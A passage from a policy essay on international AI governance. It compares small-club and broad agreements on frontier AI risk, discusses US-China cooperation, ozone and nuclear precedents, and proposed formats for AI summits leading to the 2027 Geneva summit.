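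In the illustrative example, the first four states could stay at 7 while each of the other six accepted its own limit. The table shows the results if those six share the remaining activity equally. The last column gives the strictness of the weakest rule that any of the ten states follows.

| Arrangement | Effect if the first four hold 90% | Effect if they hold 60% | Weakest rule in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
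| One rule for all ten, by consensus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rule for the first four, none elsewhere | 6.3 | 4.2 | 0 |
| One rule for all ten, with payments | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First four at 7, the rest at their own limits | 6.65 | 5.6 | 1 |

Including the other six on easier terms is therefore better than leaving them out, though it adds little when the first four already hold nearly everything. Gilligan's own model gives a similar result. In his example, one of five states pollutes twice as much as each of the others. Total pollution is 6 with no treaty, about 3.5 if the heavy polluter stays out of the treaty, and about 2.2 if it joins.

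But the heavy polluter in that example would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal would stop the treaty from taking effect. He acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without some of the relevant states. A government that expects its rivals to slow down even if it doesn't join would be similarly tempted to stay out of an AI agreement.

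Some rules also have to be the same for everyone. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off can be real in such cases and gives the example of European monetary union, where members share one money supply. A ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model is similar. If nine countries enforce it and a tenth doesn't, people everywhere can download the model from the tenth. Testing, incident reporting and help for regulators can vary much more from country to country.

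The last column of the table matters more for these dangers than the averages do. Pollution adds up, so it makes sense to add up countries' cuts. One engineered pandemic could kill millions however careful most countries had been, so the least careful country with the means to cause one may matter most. By that standard the small group scores 0, and payments do best. But if only two of the ten states could carry out the activity, the other eight would not count.

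Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same deal wastes incentives, because some states can comply more easily than others, but that tailoring a deal to each state requires much more negotiation. A small group could probably manage a few separate deals, but not a hundred.

Research since Gilligan partly supports both sides. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the supposed dilemma "too simple and probably misleading", because an agreement can be deep in several ways. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large group of states first negotiates a trade deal, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. The theoretical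 paper *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a coalition can start small and grow large. These results support starting with a small group more than keeping the group small.

### The United States and China

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN Scientific Panel. Companies from the two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to UN News (2026). If each country's share of risky activity equals its share of computing power, a rule of strictness 7 adopted by both countries would have an effect of 6.3 on the scale above. If only the United States adopted it, the effect would be 5.25. If every other country banned the activity completely and those two did nothing, the effect would be 1, the same as the weakest consensus.

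Computing power is a rough proxy, because some of those machines run existing models or do work unrelated to catastrophic risk, and a company can rent a computer in another country. But counting leading models gives the same result, so any small agreement on building frontier AI has to include both countries.

It is unclear whether the United States and China would agree on anything strict. Cooperation looks easy in the illustrative example because the strictest states happen to hold most of the activity. Victor's case for small groups assumes that a group of enthusiastic countries exists, and an article from the Council on Foreign Relations identifies this assumption as its weak point. If the United States would accept a 2 and China a 3, they would settle on 2, and the effect would be 1.8, which is much worse than four enthusiastic states achieve with 60% of the activity.

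Nobody knows the real numbers. The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures, which suggests that the American number is currently low. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their July 2026 discussion disagreed about China. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Others thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change China's position. Participants also noted that Chinese law uses the same categories of risk as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

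Climate diplomacy gives some idea of what happens when the most important countries meet reluctantly. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, argues that a club with most of the major emitters would face the same obstacles as the UN talks. Leaving out the reluctant ones would make agreement easier but reduce its effect on emissions. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, a few leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, produced an accord after two weeks of deadlock among all the countries. Falkner says they managed this by avoiding the hardest question, how to divide the emissions cuts. If the United States and China met to discuss AI, they might likewise agree on principles quickly and then get stuck on who has to slow down and by how much.

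Falkner contrasts climate with the early trade talks that began in the 1940s, in which a small group of countries cut tariffs quickly because each gained fairly soon from the others' cuts. Restraint on frontier AI could resemble trade in this respect. If two governments each fear that the other will have an accident or gain a military advantage, each benefits immediately from the other's restraint. But neither would count on that benefit unless it could check that the other was keeping its word, and major powers have usually resisted strict monitoring of environmental agreements.

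Monitoring may be easier for frontier AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that the largest training runs need huge, visible and expensive data centres, and that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. He estimates that by 2030 one of these runs could use five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. The two governments might still start with something less sensitive than training. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion suggested starting with incidents involving openly published models, or with reporting on risks to the financial system.

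### Where other states matter

An agreement between the two countries that build frontier models would still depend on other countries in several ways, most immediately because developers publish some models for anyone to download. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes far less. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy a published model, remove its safeguards and use it in a country that has not signed the agreement.

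Chinese companies have published many such models. Participants in the July discussion thought China had helped other countries build AI capacity more through these releases than through diplomatic promises. They also said that some firms abroad were choosing Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. An agreement that included China could restrict future releases by these companies, but it could not recall the models people had already downloaded.

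A company that disliked the two countries' rules could also train its next model somewhere else, if it could get chips, electricity and a cooperative government. In the illustrative example, the four states that hold 90% of the activity would lose their advantage over the payment scheme if about a fifth of it moved abroad. Moving a five-gigawatt data centre is slow and hard to hide, so relocation is probably a smaller problem than copying, at least for the largest models. Relocation would become a bigger problem if a wealthy country tried to attract these companies.

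The people who misuse a model may live anywhere. If a group in a country outside the agreement used a stolen or downloaded model to design a pathogen, officials in Washington and Beijing would need local police to find the group and local laboratories to refuse suspicious orders. A country can do both without an AI industry. Governments that received training and equipment through a wider agreement would have more reason and more ability to help.

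Some countries that don't build leading models have considerable power over those that do, because they make the chips or the machines that produce chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain can each be done by only one to three companies. By contrast, each of the nuclear goods that international export rules cover has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The most important chip companies include TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The Netherlands belongs to the American-led Pax Silica partnership, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles in a separate statement. If either stopped cooperating, American controls on advanced chips would be much harder to enforce.

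Belfield wants to use this concentration to reward countries for joining. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Chips would then be what Victor calls a club good, a benefit that members can keep from outsiders. But Belfield assumes that more computing power will remain the main way to improve AI, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient training methods or could spread training across many small sites.

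### The ozone treaty and nuclear export controls

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, is the most encouraging precedent for starting small. Gilligan notes that it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it controlled. Their share was well above the 71% threshold in the illustrative example. A group of the same size without the largest consumers would have achieved much less.

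The treaty then gained members through rewards and penalties. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years before the limits applied to them. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they agreed to set up a fund, which India and China had insisted on, to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

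Falkner points out that nobody challenged the trade restrictions under world trade rules, partly because all the major economies had agreed to be bound by the treaty. But the United States, China and India fought the European Union's plan to charge foreign airlines for their emissions. A small group's penalties seem to work better against minor economies outside the group than against major ones. The United States and China could probably persuade most countries to accept conditions on chips if they acted together. Without China's agreement, the same conditions look like an American attempt to hold back a rival.

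The payments would also be harder to arrange for AI. The ozone fund helped countries replace one industrial chemical with another, at a modest cost to the donors. A country that gives up frontier models has no obvious substitute for them. At the UN in 2026, developing countries asked for wide access to AI and the means to use it, which would cost far more than the ozone fund did. Falkner doubts that rich countries would pay for large emission cuts in countries that compete with them economically. The same doubt seems to apply to AI, although few American or Chinese companies would see a testing laboratory in Kenya as competition.

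Nuclear export controls are a less comfortable precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to build any. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament, and the other members could expect help with peaceful nuclear energy. India considered the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then agreed on stricter export rules in private meetings in London. Their organisation, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members.

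Many countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group resented it. Developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement have repeatedly complained that export controls interfere with their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The group made this complaint harder to answer in 2008, when it exempted India, which had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from a central rule at America's request but did not do the same for Pakistan.

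The controls have probably still done some good. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many experts expected in the 1960s, although American security guarantees also gave some countries less reason to want them. Pakistan nevertheless built its bomb with designs and parts that the engineer A. Q. Khan and his network obtained from Europe and elsewhere. A narrow agreement among exporters slowed the spread of weapons despite resentment, but that resentment gave determined outsiders a justification for evading the rules. An AI model is a set of files, so it is much easier to smuggle than a centrifuge.

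Similar complaints about AI are already common. In a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and colleagues criticise export controls and "technological blockades" as products of a zero-sum mindset that makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety. They also argue that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading. The complaint is partly self-interested, since China is the main target of American chip controls, but Pakistan raised a related fear at the UN that a slowdown could become gatekeeping.

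### What excluded states may join

China has offered other countries an alternative. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, whose leaders' meeting the United States skipped. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed its founding agreement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The organisation will probably be based in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to help members build their own AI capability and narrow the "intelligence gap", and contrasts it with an exclusive club.

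The response so far has been modest. No Western country and few African ones took part, and the participants in the July discussion described the event as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The organisation has little direct power over frontier AI. The United States is not a member, and even if every other country joined, the members would have at most 25% of the computing power in the UN panel's estimates. The Montreal Protocol also started with roughly twenty-nine states, but those states consumed most of the world's CFCs.

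It still matters as a sign of what states may do if others leave them out. A finance minister who wants computing power and trained staff has a reason to join any organisation that offers them, whatever its view of catastrophic risk. The low African participation suggests that being left out of Western groups is not enough to drive countries into China's, so the contest for their support is still open. The United States is competing for that support with Pax Silica, but many of the partnership's signatories have wanted reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models since the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Several participants in the July discussion feared that the two organisations would divide AI governance into American and Chinese camps.

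Such a division would be particularly bad for a small agreement on severe risks, because the two countries it needs most would lead opposite camps. A government that had joined one camp for its chips or models would also find it harder to help enforce rules the other camp had written.

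## Summit formats meant to combine legitimacy and focus

Sessions within a summit can differ in size. Organisers could have a few governments negotiate about frontier models while a hundred others discuss AI in schools and hospitals, or they could leave some of the work to another body. Four questions help compare the designs proposed or tried: who decides, who is heard, what keeps severe risk on the agenda when the host changes, and what happens between meetings.

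At present, each host government answers all four for its own year. France therefore did not have to explain why the Paris text left out the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on, and no official was responsible for following up with the companies that missed the Paris deadline for their safety frameworks.

### The two-track model

The most detailed design comes from Velasco and colleagues, including Robert Trager of Oxford, Yoshua Bengio and several researchers based in China. They would split the summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a small group of governments would work on advanced AI, including cross-border risks, compatible regulation and geostrategic questions. Track 2 would be a larger gathering about using AI in the public interest. Governments would do most of their work on political declarations in Track 1.

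A country would enter Track 1 by meeting criteria that members agree on and periodically review. Velasco and colleagues suggest four: national AI capabilities, legal authority over the companies that build the leading models, a concentration of experts, and existing or forthcoming regulation. They expect these criteria to produce about 16 members. Seven are European: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the EU itself. The other nine are the United States, Canada, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates.

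Eleven of the 16 members took part in Bletchley's closed session on testing. The other five are China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. China is the second-largest builder of frontier models. With China and India, the group would represent almost half of the world's people, compared with about one in seven in that session.

But no African or Latin American country is on the list. Kenya's omission is awkward because the country already belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes when Velasco and colleagues were writing. The criteria are loose enough that the existing members could either admit Kenya or keep it out.

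The leading AI companies would also take part in Track 1. If only countries can be members, Velasco and colleagues would make the companies observers, who can usually attend and speak but not vote. They think including the companies would keep the talks technically informed and make companies more likely to carry out what governments agree on. Civil society has no equivalent place in Track 1. Track 2 would be open to a wider set of countries, invited by the host or proposed by a steering committee of Track 1 members.

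Three successive hosts would plan together, as successive holders of the EU Council's rotating presidency do when they agree a shared 18-month programme. The steering committee would keep a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda for Track 1, while each host would set the agenda for Track 2. Under this system, South Korea, France and India would have prepared the Paris summit together, and Korean officials could have insisted on a session about thresholds. The French government could still have kept the subject out of the final declaration, because hosts would make the final decisions on what their own summits produce.

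Velasco and colleagues want annual summits with a smaller meeting of ministers and technical experts in between. The core group would use it to review new research, check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next summit. The group could have used such a meeting in late 2024 to ask each company that signed at Seoul about progress on its framework, several months before the deadline. A small permanent team would keep the records and work with staff the host appoints. Velasco and colleagues prefer this to a full secretariat inside an existing organisation, partly because some governments might distrust a body such as the OECD, which China has not joined.

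The rules Velasco and colleagues propose for choosing hosts need more work. The summit would rotate between regions, and Track 1 countries in the region would bid two years ahead. Africa would never get a turn unless an African country first joined Track 1. Switzerland is not one of the 16 Track 1 countries, so it could not have bid for 2027, even though Velasco and colleagues want hosts to be neutral places that the major AI powers are willing to visit. One repair would be to let any country bid and to give the winner a Track 1 seat for the three years it spends as next, current and past host.

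The model would guarantee frontier AI a place on the agenda of every summit, but members would decide how to use it. The United States, which would be one of the most powerful members, reportedly objected to a mention of existential risk in the Paris text. Track 1 could spend two days on chip exports, which also count as a geostrategic question, and never discuss loss of control. The right companies attended the G7 meeting in Évian, but the French hosts did not make catastrophic risk a main subject. A fixed item, such as an annual report from each company on its thresholds, would be harder to avoid than a general heading.

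### What changed by July 2026

In an update published eighteen months after the original memo, Velasco and colleagues found progress mainly in scale. More countries were taking part, the UN had started its Global Dialogue, and summit hosts had been announced up to 2028. But the series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas chosen by hosts and a secretariat put together for each meeting. They think this limits its long-term effect on policy.

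They still recommend two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and additional technical meetings, and they now describe the main task as institutional maturity. Their original timetable called for governments to name the next three hosts and start on a secretariat within six months. Naming hosts was easier because it requires nothing from the other governments, whereas a secretariat needs money and some agreement about who directs its staff.

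Timing explains only part of the slow progress. The memo came out a week before the Paris summit, too late to affect the French plans. But the Indian hosts had a year to use it and still set their own agenda. The Swiss government had both the memo and the update before it settled its priorities for Geneva.

### Three objections

Critics can fairly object that Track 1 leaves decisions to a selective group, and Velasco and colleagues accept that outsiders may see such a group as elitist. They reply that a small group is more likely to reach concrete results, that clear criteria give other countries a way to join, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly.

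The last reply is the weakest. It would satisfy a government that wants a say on AI in general, but a Peruvian health minister worried about an engineered pandemic needs a hearing on that danger. The UN Dialogue has not reliably provided one, since the co-chairs left severe risk out of their list of emerging agreements. Track 1 members would have a better answer if they showed their draft texts to the Track 2 governments before adopting them and replied in writing to their comments. Members could do that without publicly discussing any particular model's flaws.

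Track 2 could also become a showcase. If governments negotiate mainly in Track 1, Track 2 delegates have less to decide, and companies with products to demonstrate will fill the programme. Hickok and colleagues, who already compare the summits to trade shows, want "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, which is nearly the opposite of what Velasco and colleagues propose.

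Velasco and colleagues say that Track 2 can produce results of its own. They also warn against token participation, citing the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an earlier international initiative, as an example of how little non-governmental members can achieve without real influence. The charters that about 20 countries endorsed in New Delhi suggest that a broad summit can do more than display products if officials spend months preparing texts.

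Summits can choose between broad and narrow participation topic by topic. Campaigners who collect reports of AI accidents and companies that keep their own logs should design an incident reporting system together, because each has evidence the other lacks. They do not need to meet together when a government describes a newly found way to steal a model. Permanently separating the tracks would rule out useful mixed discussions about frontier AI.

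The most serious practical objection is that hosts have no reason to give up control. A government pays for the summit and takes the blame if it goes badly, so it wants to choose the subject. Velasco and colleagues partly agree. They think hosts' freedom to shape the summits helped win the attention of heads of government, and that too many rules could lose it. Their compromise leaves the host in charge of Track 2 and the final results, and lets the permanent team grow gradually.

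A host would give up some control over its own summit and gain a say in the summits before and after, a benefit that Velasco and colleagues could emphasize more. This is a poor exchange for a large country that wants a single spectacular week, but it could be a good one for a smaller country with a modest budget and a long-term interest in the subject, particularly if the permanent team also saves it from having to learn the whole job.

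### Dividing the work among forums

The two tracks could instead be split among separate bodies. The UN Scientific Panel would handle scientific evidence, the Global Dialogue would give every country a voice, and the summits would focus on frontier AI. Each body would do the work its membership suits, and countries left out of the summits' small meetings would still have a place at the UN.

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence and leave policy to governments. The dialogue is a two-day annual meeting that ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so governments do not have to negotiate its wording, but they also make no commitments. The first session drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

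This arrangement does better on participation than any summit so far. A standing panel can also keep working between meetings, whoever hosts the next one. Its weakness is that nobody has the authority to make the summits concentrate on frontier AI or to make the UN take over everything else.

Supporters of the idea also disagree about who should do what. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, gives the UN bodies a much larger role than supplying evidence and a universal voice. It argues that the dialogue and the panel are uniquely placed to propose compatible safety frameworks and criteria for benchmarks, with measurable indicators. This would move some of the most technical work on frontier AI into the forum with the most members. Chatham House expects policy solutions to come from smaller expert or regional gatherings.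 A summit limited to frontier AI would compete with both the UN bodies and these smaller gatherings.

Velasco and colleagues propose connecting the forums by aligning their calendars and sharing information. They warn that, although the network of safety institutes could supply technical knowledge, relying on it too heavily might discourage countries outside it, such as China. The UN panel has an advantage here because China and the United States both belong to the body its experts come from.

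Three meetings in 2027 will be a good test of this arrangement. The dialogue meets in New York in May, the Geneva summit follows in June, and in September governments hold a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the panel and the dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* asks for ways to coordinate the dialogue, the panel and the summits in time for that review. By then the dialogue, the universal half of the arrangement, will have held the last session in its mandate, and governments will need to decide whether to continue it.

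The forums are also under some pressure to produce results. Euronews reported on 24 November that Guterres had urged countries to establish AI safety safeguards within a year (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). All three meetings fall within that year, although his own term ends on 31 December. Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI and co-led the dialogue's discussion of safe and secure AI, writes in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for addressing AI's risks "is already in our hands". If she is right, the forums lack an agreement about which of them should act on it.

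### Working groups

The Paris and New Delhi summits tried a less ambitious format, in which groups of officials and outsiders each spent several months beforehand preparing one subject. In Paris, a steering committee with outside members oversaw the preparations. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, written by a member of that committee, describes regular consultations and open calls for ideas. The Indian government added separate expert engagement groups and accredited events run by other organisations.

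The groups heard from many more people than a summit hall can hold, but they had less success with decisions. Hickok and colleagues make this complaint about both summits and recommend learning from longer-established internet governance meetings, whose organisers have worked out procedures for collecting and using outside contributions.

Working groups do not keep an agenda short, because a host can add another group to please another constituency. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, complained in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that virtually every AI topic appeared somewhere around the New Delhi summit, and its staff left unsure where serious progress could happen next.

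The format could still help with severe risk if one group continued from one summit to the next. At present, each new host government can replace the groups' subjects and chairs. If the Swiss kept a group on frontier AI open after June, with the same two co-chairs through the Emirati summit in 2028, its members could follow up on their own recommendations without the need for a new institution.

A group of this kind could also do much of Track 1's work without a list of leading AI nations. Any government could join if it accepted certain duties, such as reporting serious incidents or paying for testing staff. Kenya could then earn a place by doing the work. But the United States or China might not volunteer, and an agreement on building frontier AI needs both. Participants in Swiss consultations this year thought that willing countries could go ahead on some subjects, but that progress on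 military AI depended on the major powers.

Some work between summits does not need governments to organise it. At the Paris summit, Partnership on AI noticed that nobody had clearly defined the functions of AI assurance, or independent checks on whether AI systems do what their makers claim. According to its *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it spent a year on the problem with other organisations and published the result in New Delhi. But a non-profit can only offer its report to governments, and the next host may have other interests.

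### Citizens with a route into the talks

Civil society groups can speak about the public's interests, but the public did not choose them. A citizens' assembly offers another source of legitimacy. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them time with experts who disagree, and ask them to vote on recommendations. Members do not have to stand for election, and a company would find it hard to know in advance whom to lobby.

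What happens to a citizens' assembly's recommendations matters more than choosing its members by lot. In 2019 and 2020, a French convention of 150 randomly chosen citizens produced 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three, and his government's climate law weakened many of the rest. The members felt misled, and Macron had promised them more than any AI summit has offered the public.

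An assembly could also broaden participation without widening the agenda, because its organisers choose the question. If they asked which uses of AI worry people, the answers would probably be about jobs and children, as in the opinion studies. If they asked what a company should have to prove before releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen, people who do not work in AI would discuss severe risk. The assembly's members could then present their answer in the summit's leaders' session, and the governments could reply before the summit ends.

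Hosts would have to start planning early. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* suggests that Switzerland's experience of direct democracy could make it a champion of the public voice, but warns that last-minute planning would waste this opportunity, as it did at earlier summits. An international assembly is also much harder to organise than a national one, because organisers must provide interpreters, arrange visas and compensate people who lose wages by attending. Respondents to the Swiss consultation asked for fast-track visas and payment for participants from poorer countries to address these problems.

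### What Switzerland has announced

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo conference centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In August 2026, the Swiss government chose two priorities for the summit, which are to promote AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all and to foster its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. According to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government left this framework open enough to take account of new developments.

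Fabiola Gianotti, the Swiss government's delegate for the summit, was director-general of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her appointment is interesting for long-term cooperation because CERN has kept scientists from rival countries working together for decades. She coordinates the preparations, which the department responsible for communications leads with the foreign and economic affairs departments. The Federal Council has also asked her to attract high-level participants and help develop initiatives, so she can influence the summit's substance as well as its organisation.

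The two priorities resemble the two tracks, but they divide the subjects rather than the participants. The government has not announced a separate group of countries for frontier AI. "Safe use" also leaves out dangers that arise before anyone uses a model. It covers a hospital checking its diagnostic software, but not a model copying itself out of a laboratory.

Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, indicated some Swiss concerns at the UN dialogue in July. La Télé reports that he wanted developing countries to take part in AI and governance to work in practice. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He was speaking for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which works on human rights, so the list is not necessarily his own ranking. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder'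 process in AI governance* (2026) highlighted his demand for wider participation.

An early consultation points the same way. The technology conference GenAI Zürich and the ICT4Peace Foundation brought 42 people together in April 2026, with two Swiss ambassadors among the moderators, and collected 55 written submissions. Most of the people at the roundtable came from Swiss companies, universities and public bodies. In GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), the organisers found most agreement on five areas:

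- trusted and open AI infrastructure
- practical governance tools
- AI literacy and adoption
- human rights and humanitarian law
- access and help for smaller states

Catastrophic risk is not one of them, and some participants wanted to move the debate away from "risk rhetoric". But the contributors proposed formats for reporting incidents, procedures for adversarial testing and common benchmarks, all of which would be useful for frontier models. They also wanted a few clear workstreams, transparent choices about guests and agenda, and a follow-up mechanism in place before the summit begins. These proposals share much of the two-track model's structure, but not its main subject, catastrophic risk.

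Since then the government has begun to approve "Road to Geneva" events, which are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes one in Lausanne in September, on sovereignty, security and the governance of AI. C4DT, a digital trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL, organised another on 10 November about how Switzerland can cope with American and Chinese dominance. Its *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites American export controls on frontier models as a reason for urgency. Middle powers seem to worry about frontier AI, but often because they might lose access to it.

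So far, the Geneva summit looks most like the Paris summit, but with fewer subjects. Its host leads it, the preparations are open, and the guest list is broad. Like the Seoul summit, it also pairs innovation with safety.

| Question | Two-track model | Geneva as announced | What Geneva would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Track 1 governments on frontier AI; the host on other subjects and final results | The Swiss government, with Gianotti coordinating | A named group of governments, including the United States and China, to negotiate on frontier AI |
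| Who is heard? | Companies in Track 1; more countries and groups in Track 2 | Governments, international bodies, companies, researchers and civil society | Written replies to what the pre-events and outside groups propose |
| What keeps severe risk on the agenda? | A permanent track and a roadmap for several years | "Safe use", within one of two priorities | A session on severe risk, with a specific request to companies |
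| What happens between meetings? | A small permanent team and a technical meeting | Pre-events; an aim of lasting partnerships | Staff who stay on for the 2028 summit, and a technical meeting before it |

The request to companies would be the easiest addition and perhaps the most useful. Swiss officials could ask every company that signed at Seoul to bring an up-to-date safety framework to Geneva, and ask the six that signed the White House accord to publish a summary of what their outside auditors find. Seoul is an encouraging precedent, because Britain and South Korea got 16 companies to sign in the six months after Bletchley, and the Swiss have about the same time left.

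Money should not be a major obstacle. Rösti told a forum in September that the summit would succeed despite a rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). A closed meeting of 16 delegations costs much less than an event for thousands, and a tight budget is a good reason not to add themes. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists two other events alongside the summit, AI for Good and a symposium on public participation in AI. The Swiss could leave product displays to AI for Good and use the symposium to bring citizens' recommendations into the talks.

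Continuity will depend a good deal on the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati government plans to host in 2028 and has announced that it will also co-host in 2027, though Hickok and colleagues describe the co-hosting as unconfirmed. If the Swiss and Emirati governments work together, they could keep one group on frontier AI running through both summits, and India could join them as the previous host. That would give the series its three-host arrangement without a treaty or a vote. Getting the United States and China to join the smaller group will be harder, but Switzerland's neutrality is one of its few advantages over every previous host.
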